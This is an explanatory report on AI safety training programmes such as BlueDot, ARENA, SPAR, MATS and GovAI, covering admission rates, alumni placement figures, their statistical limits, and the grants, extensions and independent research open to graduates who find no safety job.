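# Where AI safety trainees go when no safety role opens

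## Training programmes and the routes out of them

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, for instance from systems that escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Training programmes prepare people for jobs in this field and range from a week of online discussion to a year or more of paid research. Non-profits run most of them, largely on philanthropic money, and participants attend free. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked on AI risk full time in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

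People tend to start with an introductory course, then move on to a skills bootcamp, a part-time research project with a mentor, and finally a full-time fellowship. Nobody enforces this order, and people skip or repeat steps.

### From a first course to a fellowship

The usual first step is a course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches online in small groups and counts more than 10,000 alumni. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours. Most students begin with one on AGI strategy (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. The technical course takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Each unit consists of two to three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call with about eight other students and a facilitator, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. The course is long enough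 to teach students what the open problems and the jobs are, but hardly long enough to prepare them to do one of those jobs. Much of what BlueDot suggests afterwards is more preparation, either a further 25 hours on a project with weekly check-ins from an expert, as in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, or an application to a more selective programme. BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field.

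ARENA is an engineering bootcamp that runs full-time for five weeks at a shared office for safety organisations in London, with food and housing covered. Participants work through coding exercises in pairs. An optional first week covers neural networks. The second week covers transformers, the design behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs internally. Participants then study reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do. In the last week they build a small project and plan their next step, which for most is applying for safety jobs. On average, participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks.

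ARENA's May and June 2026 programme drew 571 applications. Its report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished. Twelve participants held a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from safety work or another fellowship.

Part-time research programmes ask for less commitment and usually pay nothing. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people with a mentor for a three-month remote project at 5 to 20 hours a week, so they can take part while studying or working. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.) SPAR requires no earlier research experience, and its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. Participants should come away with finished work and a mentor who can vouch for them.

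Applicants to SPAR apply to individual projects, and each mentor picks their own team, so a person's odds vary with the number of projects they apply to. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives autumn 2025 acceptance rates of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects and 33% for those who applied to six to ten, though those who applied to more projects may also have been stronger applicants. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, has since reported 6,000 applications for the programme's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. It said that many of the extra applications were weaker, but that the number of strong ones had also risen.

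AI Safety Camp (2025) works in a similar way. Its eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026, and teams formed around projects the organisers had already chosen. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's events listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, gives 27 projects and a commitment of 10 hours a week. An earlier edition had 159 participants and a staff of two, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* presents the camp as a way into the field for people who live far from its hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The camp is very cheap to run. Its fundraising appeal for the eleventh edition asked for $40,000 to organise 25 projects, and it could have paid participants a stipend only if it had raised $300,000. Kairos, by comparison, has just raised $50 million for two years.

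A late-stage fellowship is a funded research placement, lasting a few months, that should lead directly to a safety job. MATS, with 631 alumni, is among the largest. Its fellows work 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, under a researcher from an AI company or an independent safety group. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes how the fellowship works with mentors from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The mentors pitch projects at the start, and the fellows spend about a week trying some out before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each fellow works with the mentor who pitched their project. Fellows meet their mentor at least once a week, get help with planning from a research manager, and traditionally present their results at a closing symposium.

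For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and gives technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get one. Someone who takes the longest extension can spend about fifteen months in the programme before needing a job.

The largest cohort so far, described in MATS's *Summer 2026*, had room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of that round, gives about 2,200 applicants, about 120 offers and 108 acceptances. Later steps are not always harder to enter, since MATS made an offer to roughly one applicant in eighteen and ARENA to about one in sixteen or one in nineteen, depending on which of ARENA's two counts is right.

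Fellowships lead to jobs mainly through personal connections. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they gave most weight to having worked with a candidate directly or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. A fellowship can provide either, because many mentors work at the organisations that hire.

The equivalent for governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI, is the fellowship at GovAI, a research centre in London. Fellows on the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* receive £12,000 for three months, plus help with travel to London. They spend two weeks reading about the field, choose a question with a supervisor, and write a report, article or policy paper. Selection involves a written application, a 20-minute reasoning test, a paid work test, and an interview with reference checks. The *UK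 Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for people who do not want to do research. GovAI or partners such as the UK's AI Security Institute propose its projects. A record 74 people took part in the three-month fellowships in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Pivotal Research runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time, each with an outside mentor, and offers strong projects up to six months of further funding. ERA runs a similar fellowship, though people in the field disagree about where it ranks. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post, sorts programmes by how ready an applicant should be. It places ERA, Pivotal and GovAI level with SPAR and ARENA, one step below the technical side of MATS. One reader replied that grouping SPAR and AI Safety Camp with ERA was "wild", and proposed separating part-time unpaid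 programmes from full-time paid ones, with a small elite above both. The distinction between part-time and full-time is useful, because someone who gave up a job for three months of research in London is in a different position when it ends from someone who gave ten hours a week of spare time.

### Safety, capabilities and product work

Safety work is paid or funded work whose main aim is to reduce severe risks from AI, whether technical, policy or organisational. An example is testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. The clearest example is work on pretraining, such as making it more efficient. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Product work is building, selling or running what an AI company offers its customers, such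 as building a chatbot's payment system, without directly advancing the underlying models. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, do all three kinds of work, so knowing that a graduate works at one is not enough to tell whether they have a safety job.

These definitions classify safety work by its aim and capabilities work by its effect, so one job can fit more than one of them. The interviews by MATS provide an example. Some engineers at frontier companies take a safety method that researchers have already tried out and build it into the model that customers use. The change has to reduce harmful outputs, say, without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. This is a safety job by its aim, but it looks more like product work day to day, because the engineers do production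 engineering that results in a better product. The companies fill these posts largely from their existing engineers.

ARENA teaches participants to train models by reinforcement learning, including from human feedback, and acknowledges that the skills it teaches also apply to general AI development. For that reason, one of its two main selection criteria is how likely an applicant is to pursue safety work. People disagree about whether such screening is enough to keep safety training from adding people to the capabilities workforce.

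### Unplaced graduates and rejected applicants

Rejected applicants, who never got into a safety training programme, far outnumber unplaced graduates, who finished one but have no safety job. About 2,000 people left the summer 2026 round of MATS without an offer, while 108 accepted one. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* divides rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong kind of programme, and long shots. Most of them get a standard letter with advice to reapply. The two groups need different advice because someone who has finished a research programme usually has some research to show and a mentor to ask for a reference.

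The same person can belong to both groups, for example by finishing a BlueDot course and then failing to get into a fellowship. "Unplaced" describes a person's status on a particular date. When ARENA's 2026 bootcamp ended, six of the 26 finishers had a confirmed full-time safety job starting within four months, and all six had secured it before the course began. Of the other twenty, fourteen were applying or already in a hiring process, five planned to apply later, and one was heading for a neighbouring field that combines AI safety and biosecurity.

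There are fewer openings than graduates. Kairos and Constellation, another organisation that supports newcomers, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows and around 300 fellows for other kinds of work in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. BlueDot Impact's October 2026 interview with its leader, Dewi Erwan, gives a figure of roughly two to three thousand people working full time on making AI go well. The field would have to roughly double to hire a single year's fellows. That comparison overstates the gap, since one person can complete two fellowships in a year and many part-time fellows are students who do not want a job yet. Still, the people MATS interviewed described organisations that lack the capacity to absorb the juniors coming in, and 80,000 Hours reports that some vacancies draw hundreds of applicants. Many graduates do get in eventually. MATS reports that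 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security.

### The routes

Graduates who do not find a safety job at once have six broad options, and some people try several in turn.

- Wait inside the field. They take a second fellowship or an extension, or do independent research, which means safety research outside any employer, on a grant, on savings or unpaid.
- Study, most often for a PhD in machine learning.
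- Join an AI company outside its safety teams, in capabilities or product work.
- Move into security, evaluation or government. They protect AI systems from theft and attack, test what models can do, or bring technical knowledge to a public body. Some of these posts are safety work under the definition above and some are not.
- Found an organisation, whether a charity or a company.
- Leave for ordinary work. Some who leave earn to give, taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income, and some come back later.

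## What alumni records show about destinations

About four in five people who complete a late-stage fellowship seem to go on to work in AI safety, compared with a little over a third of those who take a shorter course. The records show few alumni moving into capabilities work. These are the best published numbers, but they are weak. Most come from programmes reporting on their own graduates, sometimes using surveys that half the alumni or more did not answer. They also include much less detail about alumni who did not stay in safety. A programme will typically report that 80% of its alumni work in safety without breaking down the other 20%, the people most likely to have taken the other routes.

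### Counts from 2025 and 2026

ARENA surveys all its participants on the last day, so its figures cover all 26 people who finished in June 2026. Six of them had confirmed safety jobs, all arranged beforehand. Another fourteen were already looking for a safety job, and six of those had entered a hiring process. Two of those six said this was a direct result of spending the five weeks in ARENA's London office.

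None of the 29 people who finished the previous bootcamp, in January and February 2026, had a confirmed full-time job when it ended. ARENA recorded four people in hiring processes, 24 who were applying or planned to apply, and one who worked on alignment part-time and did not want to do more. The later group had six confirmed jobs, but ARENA had admitted a different mix of people, so the increase does not show that the course improved. Eight of the later group's 26 finishers came from safety work or another fellowship, while the earlier intake included three safety researchers.

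Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers is unusual because the organiser is also the main employer. Fellows spend four months on a safety project with a mentor from the company, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined it to work full-time on safety. Non-response is not much of a problem for this figure, since a company knows whom it has hired. But it is only a minimum for the share of fellows who went into safety work, because Anthropic says that "many more" took safety jobs elsewhere without saying how many.

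MATS has reported the share of its alumni working in the field several times, each time for a slightly different group. When it recruited for its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of those who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its advertisement for the summer 2026 fellowship gave "about 80% of alumni" without a date limit, so the figure seemed to cover all 446 fellows to date. The more recent figure is 75% of those who graduated before 2026. The drop could mean that the 2025 graduates have had less time to find work, that jobs have become harder to get, or that some earlier alumni have left the field. The published percentages are not detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

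Other programmes publish less. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but these could include jobs outside AI safety. The founder of ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, counted about 150 of some 400 alumni (roughly 38%) as working in the field in mid-2026, and advised readers to discount the number because it came from the programme's founder. Some of the 150 are "at MATS", which could mean they are staff or fellows still in training.

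ERA has supported more than 200 fellows, but its *Alumni outcomes* page gives no placement rate. It lists the employers of 27 fellows who were selected because they work on reducing risks from frontier AI. The list shows that ERA fellows can reach the UK's AI Security Institute or Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, but not how often they do. It also goes out of date. One former fellow is listed at GovAI but, according to a profile higher up the same page, now works at Microsoft.

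### LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships

The broadest dataset comes from someone outside the programmes. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who took part in nine late-stage fellowships. MATS accounts for 218 of them and GovAI for 118. The other fellowships are ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, PIBBSS and IAPS, which between them cover technical research, policy and journalism.

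Clay found that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. About one in nine had later done another fellowship. When a reader asked how many worked for frontier companies, and in which roles, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting anyone explicitly on a safety team.

That 4.5% is the closest to a field-wide figure for alumni who join frontier companies in non-safety roles, but it doesn't measure how many do capabilities work. It could include people who build billing software or handle government relations as well as people who train the next model, and it leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company.

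Clay rightly called the 80% figure "directional". Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye who worked in safety, without a formal definition. The profiles include current participants as well as alumni, and someone midway through a fellowship could easily be mistaken for someone working in the field. Clay could also find only people who had listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, whom Clay estimated to be roughly a third to a half of all alumni. People who have returned to ordinary software work may be less likely to list it, though it would still look respectable on their CVs.

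Two readers said they were surprised the share was so high. Clay replied that MATS has a similar figure, but agreed it would be surprising if all nine fellowships kept people in the field as well as MATS does. MATS supplies only a third of the sample, so if about 80% of its alumni stay, the other eight fellowships must also average about 80% for the total to be 80%.

### Earlier surveys

In the third quarter of 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni and received 123 replies, perhaps a quarter of the people it had trained by then. A later MATS analysis breaks down 106 of these replies by cohort, but its employment figures are inconsistent. Across all cohorts, its table shows about 95% of respondents at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier company, including all 18 respondents in one cohort. The text below the table gives 50% to 80% or more for safety organisations. Someone probably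 miscoded the answers, and those columns are best ignored. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound.

The 2024 survey is older but much better documented. MATS wrote to alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control" to describe their current work and 29% chose "conducting alignment research independently". MATS reported the combined figure, 78%. One respondent, or 1.4%, chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

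These categories covered quite different situations. One person worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established safety group in Berkeley. Another was doing an interpretability project at the part-time AI Safety Camp. A third was a postdoc in an unrelated subject who thought about alignment in their spare time. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first interview, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. One alumnus had spent years applying for every safety post they could practically take, and had found living on short-term grants too stressful.

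MATS first published the capabilities figure as 7%, counting five people, and later corrected it. Two of the five had not finished the programme during the period the survey covered. Two others had finished in that period but did not answer until September 2024, after MATS had closed the dataset. That left one person out of 72. Adding the two late replies would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would be misleading because it would leave out several other alumni who had also replied late.

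The job descriptions of the three eligible people show how much the answers depend on what respondents understand by "capabilities". According to MATS, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team and another worked there on both alignment and pretraining. The third was involved with safety-related start-ups at an incubator, which is not capabilities work under the definition used here. The opposite error is also possible. MATS told a reader that people on safety teams at frontier companies generally chose the alignment category, but that some also chose capabilities.

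A smaller follow-up is the most useful record of what happens to people who do not get the job they wanted. It covers 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension of MATS from April to July 2024. MATS reached 18 of them about five months after the extension ended. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no paid position.

MATS also sorted the 18 by type of position. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing a PhD, three were out of work, one had co-founded a safety organisation, and one was building skills in industry outside safety. The summary puts the share at technical safety organisations at 6%, or one person, while the body of the report puts about 17%, or three people, at established organisations. Three is more likely to be right, because the categories then add up to 18. On that count, at most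 four of the eleven people working full-time on safety had a job at a safety organisation, including the co-founder. The rest were independent researchers or PhD students.

Most of these fellows had hoped to join a frontier company's safety team, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join a frontier company and succeeded. One person got a technical job at one, but not in safety. Three people had no work, which MATS called a partial failure to prepare them for what came next. It noted that fellows often had no backup plan, and also pointed to the gap between the number of safety jobs and the number of researchers who wanted them.

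For shorter courses, the best record covers the online alignment course that BlueDot ran in 2022. BlueDot checked the LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts of all 342 people it had admitted for signs of safety-motivated work, and added answers from a January 2024 survey. It counted 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at admission. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%. Some of the 342 may never have attended, since BlueDot did not reliably track attendance that year, so the share among people who took the course could be higher.

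### The figures compared

| Group | People and timing | Method | In safety work | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 26 finishers, last day | Survey of everyone | 23% had a confirmed job | 4% heading for a neighbouring field |
| ARENA, January–February 2026 | 29 finishers, last day | Survey of everyone | No confirmed full-time jobs | Not given |
| Anthropic fellows | Past cohorts since early 2025 | Employer's own count | Over 35%, at Anthropic alone | Not given |
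| ML4Good | About 400 alumni, mid-2026 | Founder's count | About 38% | Not given |
| Nine fellowships, Clay | 647 profiles, various times after | LinkedIn, judged by eye | About 80% | About 4.5% at frontier companies outside safety teams |
| MATS, graduates before 2025 | All alumni from that period | MATS's own tracking | 80% | Not given |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 18 of 36, five months after | Survey and interviews | 61% full-time | 17% without work, 6% in industry outside safety |
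| MATS, first four programmes | 72 of about 157, in 2024 | Survey | 49% in alignment work, 29% independent | 1.4% in capabilities |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 342 admitted, about two years after | Online profiles and survey | 36% | Not given |

The gap between roughly 80% for late-stage fellowships and 36% to 38% for shorter courses would remain even with considerable error in the figures. But the programs attract different people, so the gap doesn't show that fellowships are twice as good at getting people into the field. Fellowships choose a small number of applicants, many of whom already have research experience and have settled on a safety career, whereas many people take an introductory course to find out whether they want a career in safety.

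The figures for capabilities work are less settled. The survey found 1.4%, and Clay's 4.5% measures something broader. MATS has also said its career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80% work in safety, that ratio implies about 10% in capabilities, several times the survey figure.

### How far missing answers could move the results

Readers can calculate exactly how wrong a survey could be if the people who ignored it differ from those who replied. Suppose a share *r* of alumni replied, and a share *p* of those were still in the field. If the replies are accurate, the true share of alumni still in the field is between *r* × *p*, if nobody else stayed, and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*), if everybody else did.

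The MATS survey of 2024 received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, so it went to about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. Of those who replied, 56 (78%) reported alignment work or independent research. The true share among all 157 could be anywhere from about 36% (56 people), if no one who did not reply had stayed in the field, to about 90% (141 people), if all of them had. If people who did not reply were half as likely to have stayed as those who replied, the share would be about 57%.

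For capabilities work, the same method gives a range from under 1% (one person out of 157) to 55% (if everyone who did not reply had gone into capabilities), so we can conclude almost nothing from the survey alone. Nobody thinks all the nonrespondents did that, but a person who now works on pretraining might well feel awkward about filling in a form from a safety programme. Two of the three eligible people who eventually chose "capabilities" answered after the deadline, which fits with such reluctance, though with numbers this small it could easily be chance.

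Half the group replied to the extension follow-up, so the true share working full-time on safety could be anywhere from 31% to 81%, and the share without work anywhere from 8% to 58%. Clay's study has no non-respondents, but missing profiles create the same uncertainty. If Clay found profiles for half of all alumni, a share of 80% among those found could be anywhere from 40% to 90% among all alumni.

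Some evidence suggests that the 2024 MATS survey was roughly accurate. MATS said at the time that it was looking up every alumnus separately, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. Its later figure of 80% is close to the survey's 78%. If the two figures cover similar people and use a similar definition, alumni who didn't answer the survey had stayed in the field about as often as those who did. But the later figure includes newer cohorts, and MATS decides what counts as safety work for both figures.

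### What the percentages leave out

Non-response matters more because programmes don't all count the same things. A programme that measures its own results has to decide many borderline cases, such as a security engineer at OpenAI or a PhD student with one chapter on interpretability, and it has an interest in counting them as successes. It also chooses which figure to advertise. These choices can favour the programme without any dishonesty. MATS's correction to the capabilities figure favoured MATS, but MATS explained the calculation and described the jobs of all three people, so readers can disagree with it. Readers have no comparable way to check BlueDot's 25%.

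Counting independent research as safety work makes the biggest difference to MATS's 78%. Independent researchers are 21 of the 56 people behind that figure, and without them it falls to 49%. Some of the 21 probably had grants, and funded research is safety work by any reasonable definition. Others may have been living on savings while they looked for a job, in which case the 78% would count unplaced graduates as successes. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two groups. MATS also used a generous definition of employment in its figure for people without work, counting any paid position as a job, including a place on another programme.

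The figures can be too low or too high depending on when alumni are counted. On the last day of a five-week course most people have had no chance to find a job, so ARENA's 23% is a poor guide to where its participants will be a year later. A figure for people who finished a fellowship six months ago may be too high, because some of them will still be on an extension or a first grant and few will have had time to give up. Clay suggests using the LinkedIn data to count how many people are still in the field one, two and three years after a fellowship, which would help with both problems, but has not yet done so.

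Some trainees already worked in AI safety before they started. On BlueDot's 2022 course, 18 people did. If all 18 stayed in the field, then 105 of the other 324 (32%) moved into it. At ARENA, the six people with confirmed jobs may mostly have been between safety jobs.

Even a perfect count of destinations would not measure a programme's effect, which is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the programme. The six ARENA participants with jobs are the clearest case, because the course cannot have caused job offers that came before it, though it may have made those participants better at the work. Fellows may also be people who would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests considerable commitment before the programme began. BlueDot tried to estimate how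 many of its 105 would otherwise have stayed out of the field, but relied on their original career plans and their own later answers.

A better test would also follow rejected applicants. MATS says that in its summer 2026 round, each mentor or group of mentors ranked applicants, made offers to the top ones and put others on a waiting list. The last person to get an offer and the first to miss out are probably very similar. If, across many such pairs, the two groups worked in safety at different rates eighteen months later, the fellowship would be the likely reason. MATS could look up most of the outcomes online without another survey.

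None of these programmes has published a comparison of this kind. Even if one did, a single cohort would contain few close cases, and the result would apply more to borderline applicants than to the strongest. The comparison also would not show whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. If so, the fellowship changed who got the job without adding anyone to the field.

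## Second fellowships, grants and independent research

Many unplaced graduates first try to stay in the field without a job, by training longer or doing research while they keep applying. The extra time helps most when it produces something a hiring manager can look at, such as a finished paper. Nobody seems to have published figures on how long people wait or how many eventually find a safety job.

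### Extensions

The simplest option is to stay on the same programme. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says that fellows who want its extension need a strong research project and their mentor's endorsement. Reviewers also assess their work from the first twelve weeks without seeing whose it is. MATS says about three quarters of fellows continue. Since about four in five applications succeed, nearly all fellows must apply, so taking an extension doesn't indicate that a fellow has failed to find a job. According to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, about 70% of its recent fellows have gone on to funded extensions.

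Fellows on an extension see their mentors less often and have to manage their own research. They are mainly expected to produce a publication. In its review of the 2024 extension, MATS found that most fellows had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from publishable results. By the end of the extension, about 75% had released a paper, a blog post or code. MATS reports that 57% had a paper accepted at a conference, but describes this in one place as a share of those who published and in another as a share of the whole group. The figure for the whole group is therefore either 43% or 57%.

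Fellows on the 2024 extension had to find their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. MATS now arranges the funding, so some people who would once have done independent research on a grant are now extension fellows.

In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months. One of its tracks is meant partly for MATS alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", which makes it the closest thing to a programme for unplaced graduates. But it takes only experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, and at most 30 a year, a small fraction of the fellows the field trains.

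### Another fellowship

In Clay's LinkedIn data on nine fellowships, 72 of the 647 people (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. About 13 did both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
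| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |

The rows add up to more than 647, probably because some people attended two of the nine programs. The "after" figures evidently leave out extensions, since most MATS fellows take one. They are also somewhat too low, because the data include current fellows, who have not had time to do another fellowship.

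Clay was surprised that more than one in ten fellows did another fellowship, since none of the nine programmes is designed to be much more senior than the rest, and thought this looked inefficient. One reader disagreed, arguing that a fellowship provides money and mentoring for a career change, and that it is natural for some people to need three months of that, others six, and some never to make the change. Another reader, who had applied to several of the programmes, saw MATS and GovAI as more senior than Pivotal, ERA and Talos. If that is right, some of the repeat fellows were moving to a more senior programme.

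The figures for ERA and MATS fit that account. ERA alumni were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while at MATS it was the other way round. That is the pattern to expect if people use ERA to qualify for something more selective. The other programmes fit less well. Other fellowships were common both before and after Talos, and GovAI's before and after figures are close together.

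Even when a second fellowship is a promotion, it takes a place that a newcomer could have had. MATS turns away most of its applicants, so this loss is probably large. Whether it is justified depends on how much more a person gains from a second fellowship than a newcomer would from a first, and nobody has measured that. Clay's data could show whether people who did two fellowships end up in safety jobs more often than people who did one. The comparison would be hard to interpret, though, because people who repeat may be both more committed and less employable.

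Applicants for a second fellowship also have to support themselves until it starts. Applications for the winter 2027 round of MATS closed on 6 September 2026, offers were due by mid-November, and the programme starts on 19 January. Someone who applied on the last day would wait four and a half months and then receive $19,200 over twelve weeks. That averages about $2,700 a month over the seven months from the deadline to the end of the programme, plus housing during the fellowship.

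### Career-transition grants

A career-transition grant pays one person's living costs while they retrain or do research. For years, people usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants to individuals and organisations from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million in total. In the year to March 2023, its busiest documented year, the fund approved 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of about $35,000, according to figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*.

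The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, partly because other funders now make many grants of this kind, as its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Older advice can therefore mislead readers. For example, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* still recommends the fund as the best source of money.

The main open programmes are BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* and smaller Rapid Grants, Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, a successor to the closed fund.

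| Programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Awarded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About two weeks | $5.3 million in 84 grants |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About five days | $4.3 million in about 1,360 grants |
| Coefficient Giving | Not stated | Six weeks, as a target | Not stated |
| EA Funds | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | No target yet | New in 2026 |

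BlueDot's average career-transition grant is about $63,000, enough to live on for most of a year in many places. Its average rapid grant is about $3,200, which would cover about a month of living costs.

The two larger funders, BlueDot and Coefficient Giving, have different requirements. BlueDot wants evidence that applicants have already started, through research, writing or comparable work elsewhere. Grantees must work on the transition full-time without another job, send weekly updates, and write a short report at the end. If they find a full-time job, they return the unspent money. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's or a PhD, and it can't send money to about two dozen countries, including India and China. Coefficient Giving does pay for degrees and accepts applicants from any country, but it looks for people who could not get enough money elsewhere. Examples of what it would fund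 include three months of study for a security certificate and six months of interpretability projects.

Coefficient Giving also profiles four past recipients. One of them, Bryce Cai, had co-founded a biology software start-up and received three to six months of support to move into technical safety. Cai planned to work through introductory projects but instead took an internship at SecureBio and built a test of how well AI agents can design proteins. SecureBio then offered Cai a full-time job. Cai estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant. This modest estimate is probably realistic for a strong candidate. But a funder chooses such cases because they went well, and Coefficient Giving doesn't say what share of recipients found work.

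EA Funds is less interested in paying individuals to retrain. Its new fund can support training, but its main purpose is to start new projects and organisations. EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people and too few organisations to employ them. This is a serious objection to career-transition grants in general, because a grant can make one applicant more competitive, but if the number of jobs stays the same, another applicant loses out. The argument is weaker where organisations leave posts unfilled because they can't find a good enough candidate. The fund is also small so far, with about $1 million, which pays for between 7 and 100 grants at its usual sizes.

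EA Funds also warns that applicants who can't get an answer in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good. Graduates who need money within a month have few places to apply apart from BlueDot.

### Independent research and contract work

Independent researchers choose their own questions, and some love it. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months of trying different areas, with a week or two on an open problem in each, and calls the life "fantastic". Most complaints come from people who did it for longer.

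One alumnus who answered MATS's 2024 survey called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that contacts from the programme had made a great difference. In the same survey, 46% of alumni said they would benefit from more introductions to possible collaborators, compared with 39% who wanted job recommendations.

Lack of feedback is probably more damaging, because it can waste months of work. A governance researcher commenting on *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* had to drop a project when someone else's paper appeared, and wrote that without a mentor it was hard to tell whether a question was the right one. *Retrospective* is a severe example, written by a researcher whose full-time contract with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ended one September. The researcher set aside that month to work out which kind of safety research was worth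 doing, had no answer by the end of it, and carried on without setting a new deadline. Two months later the researcher had almost stopped working, dreaded sitting down at the desk, and avoided people out of embarrassment at having so little to show.

The researcher's months alone ended in January, when they joined ARENA, a training programme, to improve at engineering. They talked through half-formed ideas with other people in the London office and built a first version of an experiment in a weekend with an evaluator from Apollo Research. That experiment became a SPAR project with a team of four, and by the summer the researcher had a job in AI security. The programme seems to have been more useful to this person than the months alone, even though moving from a research contract to a bootcamp looks like a step backwards on paper and would be classed as inefficient in a count of repeat training.

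*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* is by a software developer who set aside six months in 2022 to become a research engineer at an AI company and was still independent in 2024. The war in Ukraine and a move to another country took up much of the first year, and funding from a grant and a bootcamp stipend was never stable. The developer then spent 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on a project begun at AI Safety Camp. It led to a paper at a conference workshop, but the developer concluded that the team should have published what it had when the camp ended.

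The same developer had more success with paid piecework. The UK's AI Security Institute offered bounties for new tests of AI models, and the developer won one, spending a few hours on the application and about three weeks on building the test. The developer judged that this achieved more than taking part in MATS or ARENA, in a fraction of the time. One case can't show that bounties are usually a better use of time, but a paid task comes with a client who already wants the work.

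People who can't afford any of this can keep their jobs. A reader of *Stop applying and get to work* pointed out that most people can find four to eight hours a week for research alongside a regular job. At six hours a week, the developer's 453 hours would have taken about a year and a half.

### When waiting pays

Waiting makes sense if the next application will contain something the last one lacked, such as a finished paper. Judging by the 2024 extension, several more months are often enough to produce one. A new mentor or collaborator who can vouch for the applicant may count for more, since hiring managers give so much weight to people they trust. This favours an extension or a second fellowship over working alone, which may produce a paper but no new referee.

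Another grant does little to help trainees meet the requirements for technical posts, such as three to five years of engineering experience. An ordinary engineering job would do more. According to MATS, most of the 16 fellows who answered a survey at the end of the 2024 extension worried about meeting such requirements. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas or location, which publishing a paper may not solve either.

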